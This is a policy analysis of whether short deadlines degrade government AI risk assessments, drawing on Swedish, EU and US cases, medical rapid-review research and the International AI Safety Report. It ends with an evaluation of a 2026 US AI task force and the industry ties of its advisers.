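The Commission wrote both proposals, and both concern the same law, but by 2025 it had made simpler rules and competitiveness a priority. Amending the law was also a smaller task than writing it. Comparing the two proposals therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the schedule.

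### What the European Ombudsman found

Three other EU cases, covering four proposals, provide clearer evidence because the Commission itself said it had skipped steps for lack of time. The cases concerned companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy, not AI. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined all three after civil society groups complained.

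The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) found maladministration. The Commission may skip an impact assessment when a matter is politically urgent, but its rules do not define urgency, and the Ombudsman thought the Commission's broad reading of the term could make almost anything urgent. In the sustainability case, she noted that the Commission's website described simplification as a "priority", which is not the same as being urgent.

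The Commission proposed the farm law on 15 March 2024, and it became law 59 days later. Instead of an impact assessment, officials had to publish a shorter document setting out the evidence. They published it more than nine months after the proposal, when legislators could no longer use it. The rules allow three months for this document, so officials could have met the deadline and still published it after the law had passed.

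The Commission's defense is strongest in this case. Farmers were protesting in many countries, sometimes violently, and the Commission feared the protests would get out of control. It consulted the four main farming organizations because they knew which rules caused trouble, and it said it already knew in general what environmental groups thought. It also argued that its rules of procedure are flexible tools, not binding law, that it had enough evidence from earlier work, and that legislators passed the proposal without substantial changes. The last point is weak because the legislators had not seen the evidence document either.

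Other faults had little to do with a shortage of time. In the farm and migration cases, the Commission could not show the Ombudsman any written decision to skip the impact assessment. In the sustainability case, it produced an email that gave no reasons, though writing them down would have taken a few minutes. In that case it also gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

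The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases in June 2026. By then the Commission had promised to record and explain such exceptions, and had listed what can make a proposal urgent: shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines and "political context". The Ombudsman considered "political context" too vague, and still feared that urgent lawmaking could become the norm.

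The AI omnibus did better than these proposals in some respects. The European Commission held an open call for evidence and issued its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) on the same day as the omnibus proposal.

### A commission that took two and a half years

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had far more time than most. Congress created it in August 2018, and it delivered its *Final Report* on 1 March 2021, 931 days later. It had 15 members, with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, as vice chair. According to the report, government agencies lent the commission civilian and military staff, and it spoke with hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government. Some of its briefings were classified.

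With its time and staff, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence produced a 756-page report with 16 chapters. Its *Appendices and Blueprints* include draft legislation and a table of recommended funding, whereas Sweden's commission left much of its legal drafting to others. The US commission also published an interim report in 2019 and several sets of recommendations in 2020, so Congress could act on some of its advice before the final report.

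More time did not make the commission more open. It met in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, took it to court. A judge had already ruled that the commission must answer requests for documents, and in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020) the same judge ruled that it must also open its meetings. *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (EPIC, 2020) dates the first public meeting to 20 July 2020, when about three quarters of the 931 days had passed.

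It did not keep companies out of the process either. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists the head of Oracle, the incoming head of Amazon and senior figures from Microsoft and Google among the members. All four companies sell cloud computing, which governments would need in order to use more AI. The members from Microsoft and Google abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest. Congress had appointed people who knew the technology, and in 2018 many of them worked for companies like these.

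Some of the commission's judgments have held up well. It warned that the United States depended too heavily on chips made in Taiwan, and it recommended restricting China's access to the machines that make advanced chips. Congress funded domestic chip factories in 2022, and the government tightened export controls the same year. The commission also warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation.

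The report did not predict how quickly ordinary people would take up general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT 21 months after the report came out, and within a few years more than a billion people were using AI. None of the report's 16 chapters is about loss of control, though one covers the risks of autonomous weapons and another covers how to make AI systems trustworthy. Congress had asked about national security and competition, so this gap probably reflects the instructions, as in other countries.

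The Swedish and American commissions reached similar diagnoses despite their different schedules. The Swedish commission found a lack of political leadership. The American commission's main message, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation* (2021), a law firm's summary, was that the government is neither organized nor funded to win. They may have agreed because the problem is easy to see, or because commissions with a mandate to strengthen their country's position tend to find that the government is doing too little.

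### The cost of being out of date

The best argument for speed is that a careful assessment can be wrong by the time anyone reads it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model took over its small, weakly defended network for the first time. If models could also take over a large, well-protected network by December, an assessment based on the April result would by then understate their abilities.

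A government might stop accepting evidence at the end of April and publish its assessment in December, after seven months of careful drafting, review and approval. The government would then tell ministers that AI models could take over small, poorly defended networks but had not beaten well-protected ones. A minister might spend the whole security budget on the weakest organizations and assume the power grid was safe for now.

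Outdated findings can be worse than the gaps that haste leaves, because they are harder to notice. A minister can see that an assessment has no likelihoods and ask for them, but an outdated finding looks the same as a current one, and thorough references make it more convincing.

Some findings become outdated faster than others. Suppose that each month a finding about what AI can do has a one in ten chance of becoming outdated, while a finding about institutions has a one in a hundred chance. After three months, 73 percent of the findings about AI would still hold. After eight months, 43 percent would, compared with 92 percent of the findings about institutions. These rates are invented, but the American commission's experience fits the pattern. Its advice on chip supply was still useful years later, while its picture of how people would use AI soon seemed outdated.

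Findings about institutions can also become outdated unexpectedly. Sweden's commission gave several tasks to the national agency for digital government. By the time the commission published its impact analysis three months later, it had learned that the government was going to merge that agency with another.

The case for speed is therefore strongest for findings about what AI can do, especially in fields such as cybersecurity where abilities change within months. But these findings go stale because of the time between the evidence cut-off and publication, which can be long even in a fast process. A 120-day assessment based on last year's tests has older evidence than a two-year study whose capability findings were updated in the final month. An assessment can miss recent results even when the gap is short. If models first beat the well-protected network on 1 December, an assessment published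 in mid-December with a mid-November cut-off would also miss that.

### Which differences haste explains

| Difference | Is haste the cause? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's impact analysis was late and brief | Probably | The commission stopped early and most of its staff left |
| Sweden left legal drafting to later inquiries | Partly | It stopped early, but the terms asked for draft laws only where needed |
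| Sweden proposed nothing on schools | No | The government had ruled it out |
| The EU's consultation on the AI omnibus was short | Partly | The August 2026 date was close, but amending a law is a smaller task than writing one |
| The AI omnibus had no impact assessment | Unclear | The Commission said that there were no options to compare |
| Four other EU proposals had no impact assessment | Largely | The Commission cited urgency, though it also had political reasons to move quickly |
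| The Commission kept poor records of its exceptions | No | Recording a reason takes minutes |
| The US commission met in private | No | It had years, and opened its meetings after a court ruling |
| Company executives sat on the US commission | No | Congress chose the members without any rush |

Haste is the most convincing explanation when the missing work takes weeks and comes late in the process, such as comparing options, estimating impacts and drafting laws. This agrees with the evidence from American drug reviews, where the damage also seemed to come near the end. Haste is a poor explanation for a document's subject, its authorship and whether outsiders can observe the process. Governments usually decide those things at the start, and they made much the same choices when they had years.

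The Swedish evidence is the strongest because one body worked from one set of instructions, but it is a single case, and the commission chose to hurry. A team that stops early because it thinks its work is good enough may lose less quality than one that a minister forces to stop. If so, an imposed deadline would do more damage than the Swedish case suggests.

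## How to work well on a short schedule, tested on the US review of 2026

Rushed assessments tend to cut the slow work that comes late in the process. Governments can protect that work by preparing more before the deadline period begins, or by publishing a first version on time and an improved one on a date already announced. The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force of October 2026, has taken one sensible shortcut by commissioning its risk study from an existing group of advisers. But most of those advisers run or invest in technology companies, which makes the study harder to trust.

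### Preparing the template and narrowing the question

A template saves time only if it has a space for everything a minister needs to know. The 17 American sector assessments of January 2024 covered almost nothing outside their template.

A good template gives each risk one row, with columns for the threat, the weakness it exploits, likelihood and severity ranges, the source and date of the evidence, a remedy, and the remedy's cost. The likelihood column should accept "unknown", but only with a reason, so that nobody leaves it blank.

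Officials should check the template for missing columns before the review period begins. Two officials could fill it in for a single sector, such as hospitals, then give a colleague the completed template and an imaginary budget. If the colleague can't decide which remedy to buy, the template needs another column.

Narrowing the question also saves time. An agency that has to assess 16 sectors in 90 days has less than six days for each. It could instead spend about three weeks on each of the four most urgent sectors and publish a list of the other twelve, explaining why it left each one out and when it will assess it. The list matters because an agency can also narrow the question as a convenient way to avoid awkward subjects. If a government leaves out loss of control and says so, critics can object while there is still time to add it.

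### What medicine has learned about shortcuts

Medical researchers have tested shortcuts for reviewing research on a large scale. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, usually by searching several databases and having two people screen the results independently. This often takes more than a year, according to *Assessing the validity of abbreviated literature searches for rapid reviews* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2016). A rapid review shortens some of the steps, and comparing it with a full review of the same question shows what the shortcuts lose.

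*Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) recalculated the main results of 2,512 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for its thoroughness, as if the reviewers had taken shortcuts. The mildest shortcut was to search only PubMed, a free database of medical articles. In about one review in ten, this changed the estimated effect of the treatment by more than 20 percent. Other shortcuts, such as ignoring small trials or using only the largest one, could distort the results much more. Depending on the shortcut, the statistical significance of the result changed in 6.5 to 38.6 percent of reviews. The errors did not consistently make treatments look better or worse.

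A different estimate doesn't always lead to a different decision, so in a study published in 2018, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues tested whether shorter searches would change the conclusions of 60 Cochrane reviews. Searching one database plus either a second database or the reference lists of the studies already found led to the opposite conclusion about 2 percent of the time. With only 60 reviews, the true figure could be as high as 9 percent. Some other conclusions would have stayed the same but become less certain, so the researchers recommend these searches only to people who can accept less certainty.

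*Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* tested a more drastic shortcut on three topics. For each topic, three people independently did a short search and screened the results alone. On the two cancer topics, all six rapid reviews reached the same conclusion as Cochrane. On the public health topic, only one of the three did. The other two found too little evidence to support any conclusion, and all three missed more than half of the 21 relevant studies.

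| Shortcut | Test | How often the result changed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching PubMed only | 2,512 reviews | Effect changed by more than 20% in about 10% |
| One database, plus a second or reference lists | 60 reviews | Opposite conclusion in about 2% |
| Short search and one screener, cancer topics | 6 rapid reviews | None |
| Short search and one screener, public health topic | 3 rapid reviews | No conclusion possible in 2 of 3 |

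An AI risk assessment is more like the public health topic than the cancer ones, because its questions are broad and much of the evidence is in company reports and unpublished papers that a single database would miss. This is a good reason to narrow the question before shortening the search. In a month, a team can probably review the question "Could today's public AI models help a novice grow a dangerous virus?" but not "What are the risks of AI?"

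Dropping the second screener is a poor way to save time. In a 2020 trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, people who screened studies alone missed 13 percent of the relevant ones, while pairs missed 3 percent. A second screener costs some salary but adds few days, because the two can work at the same time.

A full review in medicine can draw on thousands of trials, whereas for many AI risks even a full review would find little evidence. Searching faster does less damage when there is little to find, but it can't produce the missing evidence. *Expediting systematic reviews*, a 2010 survey of rapid methods, examined which biases increase when reviewers take shortcuts. A hurried AI assessment should at least list the shortcuts its authors took, so that readers can judge the likely bias.

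### Using experts who are already in place

Finding experts, checking them for conflicts of interest and arranging security clearances can take up much of a short schedule. A standing body has already done this, and its members know how to work together.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) showed how fast such a body can work in 2009, when President Obama asked it to assess a new strain of swine flu. It published its report on 24 August, about four months after doctors identified the first American cases. The council described a plausible scenario in which 30 to 50 percent of the population caught the virus and 30,000 to 90,000 people died, with a peak around mid-October.

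The peak came in late October, so the council was nearly right about the timing. It was too pessimistic about deaths, which the US government later estimated at about 12,500. Hospitals could still plan with the council's figures, and anyone could check them afterwards. A warning that "many people may die" would have been impossible to disprove and little help to a hospital deciding how many beds it needed.

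The disadvantage of a standing body is that its members are chosen before the question comes up and may not suit it. In 2009 most of PCAST's members were university scientists, some with careers in medicine and biology, which suited a question about a virus.

### Publishing a first version and revising it

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best model for publishing quickly and revising later. Governments commissioned it in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. A panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organizations advises the writers, who have published an interim report, two full reports and two short updates.

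| Publication | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 197 (from the summit) |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 257 |
| Update on AI's abilities and what they mean for risk | 15 October 2025 | 259 |
| Update on safeguards and risk management | 25 November 2025 | 41 |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 70 |

The interim report gave governments something to discuss at their next summit, in Seoul, while the writers continued working. They covered only general-purpose AI and made no policy recommendations, so they avoided a long negotiation over what governments should do.

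The first full International AI Safety Report covered late evidence in a note at the front instead of reopening every chapter. Writing stopped on 5 December 2024, and two weeks later OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, added the note about these results, and the report still came out on time.

By 2025 AI was changing too fast for a yearly report to keep up, so two updates were added, each covering one part of the subject. A government that copies this method can update its findings about AI's abilities without rewriting the rest.

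A national government can save months of reading by starting from the international report. It still has to do the national work itself, such as finding out where its hospitals and power companies are vulnerable and what protecting them would cost. The international report also doesn't give probabilities for most of the dangers it describes.

A promise to revise is easy to break. More than half of the American interim rules that GAO examined never led to a final rule, and the second round of sector assessments lost its legal basis days before it was due. The international report has kept going partly because it has a permanent secretariat and a series of summit dates that no single government can easily cancel. A government working alone could write the revision date and the responsible body into law. A later government could still change the law, but it would have to do so in public.

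### A model schedule for 120 days

The schedule below combines these methods. No government has tested it, and the stage lengths are estimates based on how long similar work has taken.

| Days | Work | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Test the template on one sector and choose the expert body | – |
| 1–3 | Publish the question, what it leaves out, the authors' interests and every date below | 3 |
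| 4–33 | Ask everyone for evidence; authors search the literature in pairs | 30 |
| 34–40 | Experts rate each risk separately, discuss their differences and rate it again | 7 |
| 41–53 | Write the draft | 13 |
| 54–56 | Check the references and figures | 3 |
| 57–86 | Publish the draft for comment; outside experts review it | 30 |
| 87–102 | Revise the draft and answer the main comments; stop accepting evidence on day 102 | 16 |
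| 103–105 | Check everything that has changed | 3 |
| 106–112 | Ministers approve the text | 7 |
| 113–119 | Reserve for delays | 7 |
| 120 | Publish, with the date of the first revision | 1 |

The public can have 60 of the 120 days to comment because the assessment team keeps working during both comment windows. Those 60 days match the American recommendation for proposed rules, and people have a draft to criticize during the second half. Announcing both windows on day 3 lets a small charity schedule its board meeting in advance. On day 18, about halfway through the first window, the team should telephone affected groups that have not replied.

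The experts rate the risks separately before they meet so that the most senior person doesn't decide the answer for everyone. If they still disagree after the discussion, the report should give the full range of their ratings. A range of 1 to 20 percent is more honest than an average of 10 percent, even though it may look embarrassing.

Only 18 days pass between the evidence cut-off and publication, compared with 55 days for the first full international report. Anything important that happens in those 18 days can go into a note at the front.

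Thirteen days is very little time to write a draft, so the writers would have to begin the descriptive parts during the first window. If they still fall behind, they should use the reserve and then cover fewer risks, rather than take time from the checks. If that is not enough, publishing a week late does less harm than publishing invented references.

A government with only 90 days could drop the first window and keep the second, when people have a draft to read. This would work only if a standing body had already gathered most of the evidence.

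### The American force and its advisers

The Super Intelligence Force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, a senior defense official.

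The study of AI risk comes from PCAST, the council that assessed swine flu in 2009. Gold reported that the study had been commissioned but gave no due date. According to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), the White House set up the task force for 120 days. If the study arrives after 12 February, the task force may no longer exist to use it. To be useful, the study should arrive at least a month earlier, by about 12 January.

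The force depends heavily on this study to cover the catastrophic risks. The force's three committees deal with reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility. None deals specifically with biological weapons or loss of control, which fall under the study's other two subjects, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

Clayton told CNBC that David Sacks, who co-chairs PCAST with Michael Kratsios, would lead the study. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Sacks as one of the officials who worry that regulation or a slowdown would reduce competition between AI companies. His position is respectable, but a study that found serious risks would strengthen the case for measures he distrusts.

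The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) names 13 members besides the two co-chairs. The table groups them by their main business.

| Main business | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed the White House's AI safety accord | Sergey Brin (Google), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 3 |
| Other suppliers of chips, servers or cloud computing for AI | Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Lisa Su (AMD) | 4 |
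| Other investors and technology founders | Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam, David Friedberg | 3 |
| Energy companies | Jacob DeWitte, Bob Mumgaard | 2 |
| University research | John Martinis | 1 |

Seven of the 13 people on the list, or 54 percent, lead or helped to found companies that develop AI or sell the computing it needs. Andreessen's investment firm has large stakes in AI companies, and counting him raises the share to 62 percent. Only two, Brin and Zuckerberg, lead or helped to found companies with leading AI models of their own. Nobody on the list comes from OpenAI or Anthropic.

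Critics noticed the imbalance well before the force existed. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* counted a single university researcher, Martinis, a physicist who works on quantum computers. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, likewise found university scientists nearly absent. None of the 13 has made a career in biosecurity, one of the three subjects of the study.

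There is a case for asking these people, who can find out things about AI models and chips that no university scientist can. The council can also bring in outside specialists on subjects its members don't know. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) allows for up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, so the president could still add several independent scientists.

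But three of the advisers come from companies whose models or chips the accord covers, and they are advising on how to hold such companies accountable. This goes further than consulting industry, because if the force copies the council's findings into its report, people from the industry will have helped write the government's assessment of their own products.

Haste did not cause the imbalance, because Trump appointed the members in March 2026, almost seven months before the force began work, to advise on American leadership in science and technology. But the 120-day limit may have made an existing council more attractive than a new panel. Trump could have asked the National Academies, which have long advised the government, for a more independent study, but they usually take much longer.

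The council does have one advantage over the force, because American law normally requires advisory groups with outside members to hold open meetings and release their papers. The law, which opened the meetings of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, probably including the force. Outsiders may therefore learn more about how the council reached its conclusions than about what the force did with them.

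### Whom the force has consulted

Kupor told Curi that he would first ask the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries for their views. He expected Clayton to talk to the intelligence agencies and the force to "stay in close touch" with the AI companies. These are sensible groups to ask about attacks on infrastructure, but his list doesn't include unions, patients, rights groups or the general public. News reports of the force's work mention no call for public comments.

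The force still has time for a comment period. If it published a draft on 30 December, it could take comments for 30 days and have two weeks left to revise the text. The holidays would make this a poor time to ask for comments, but the South Korean government used a similar period for its action plan.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, supports the task force but thinks it should involve more groups. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he expects the AI companies to set up a body to regulate themselves, as American stockbrokers have done. He warns that no one will trust the six companies that signed the accord if they alone define what safety means. He proposes that civil society groups nominate an organization to explain which harms they consider worst, and that a national laboratory help the security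 agencies decide what to measure.

Nguyen also expects that the companies, left to themselves, would measure only a few things: AI's ability to improve itself, its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. Most of these resemble the three subjects of the council's study, which leave out harms such as those to children and privacy, both of which Nguyen mentions. The force's findings on another subject, jobs and the economy, are to go to the Department of Labor instead.

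Kupor defends the force by arguing that detailed rules would soon be obsolete and could have unintended effects. He said the aim was not to write a "Ph.D. dissertation", and he is right that a longer report isn't necessarily better. A template with one row per risk could cover all three of the council's subjects in a few pages. But a short report still needs likelihoods and remedies, and his objection to fixed rules concerns what the government should do after it has assessed the risks.

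The force has meanwhile been acting as well as studying. At its first meeting, Stan reported, it discussed no new laws or rules but planned a system for companies to warn the government about hacks and other failures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the force agreed on in early December with the six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

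Supporters can fairly say that these steps did not have to wait for a perfect assessment. Curi reports that Kupor and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can be as powerful as government oversight, because directors and executives who ignore them may face trouble under securities law. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline. By 12 February the force can report whether each company has hired an auditor, but probably not what the auditors found.

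### The government's testing center

The best independent evidence for the study would come from the government's own tests of AI models. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) runs these tests. CAISSI is the newest name for the center that Anthropic asked the administration to keep in 2025.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently begun supervising the center informally. The story (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026) relies on two former officials who did not want to be named. They said that center officials had been asked to report to the office informally. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

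An earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026), supports this. It passed on a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior center officials to the White House. About six months earlier, according to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. Kratsios also co-chairs PCAST. If these accounts are right, he has some influence over both the tests and the study that should draw on them.

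Critics fear that the White House could soften or hide findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped these institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The center could use both, since it has no permanent leader and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

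Informal reporting does not prove interference, and a White House writing AI policy has good reason to talk to its testers. The lack of published results is more worrying. The center had already stopped releasing its reports on AI models by August, when members of Congress asked why. The force did not exist yet, so the 120-day schedule can't be the reason. The force could partly make up for this by publishing the center's recent results in its own report, without details that would help an attacker.

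The infrastructure part of the study has a similar problem because the Department of Homeland Security was still waiting in July to restart its sector assessments. The council therefore has no recent government assessment of each sector and would have to produce one in 120 days or rely on what companies tell it.

### What to look for in February

A weak report in February would not by itself show that 120 days was too short. The faults below have different likely causes.

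| What the finished report might lack | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of the council's study | The schedule, if the study arrived late | Compare the dates of the two documents |
| A comparison of remedies and their costs | The schedule, since this takes weeks and comes late | See whether the force asked for more time or promised a later analysis |
| Likelihoods, or reasons for leaving them out | The instructions, since rough ranges take days | See whether the charter or the request to the council asked for them |
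| New laws among the remedies | The president's aims | Look for any explanation of why the force ruled them out |
| Views from outside government and industry | Partly the schedule, mostly choice | See whether anyone invited comments in December or January |
| Results from the testing center | Decisions from before the force existed | See whether the center resumes publishing |
| The authors' financial interests | Choice, since listing them takes an hour | Look for declarations from the council's members |

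According to Curi, President Trump told the force that nothing must hold up innovation and that America must stay ahead while finding a safe way forward. The force would still have those instructions if it had an extra year. If the report recommends only voluntary measures, critics should ask whether the force compared them with binding ones before they blame the deadline.

The force could also show that 120 days can be enough by giving ranges for how likely AI is to help someone make a biological weapon, matching each danger to a remedy and its cost, and citing test results from January. That would be better than anything the American agencies produced in 2024. An appendix of disagreements would be another good sign, because a hurried group often leaves out the minority view to avoid an argument.

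The most direct way to test industry's influence will be to compare the council's study with the force's report. If the force repeats the study's recommendations on model control in nearly the same words, readers can check whether any of them first appeared in a proposal from Google, Meta or Nvidia. If it rejects some of them and explains why, the officials probably did their own thinking despite the short schedule.
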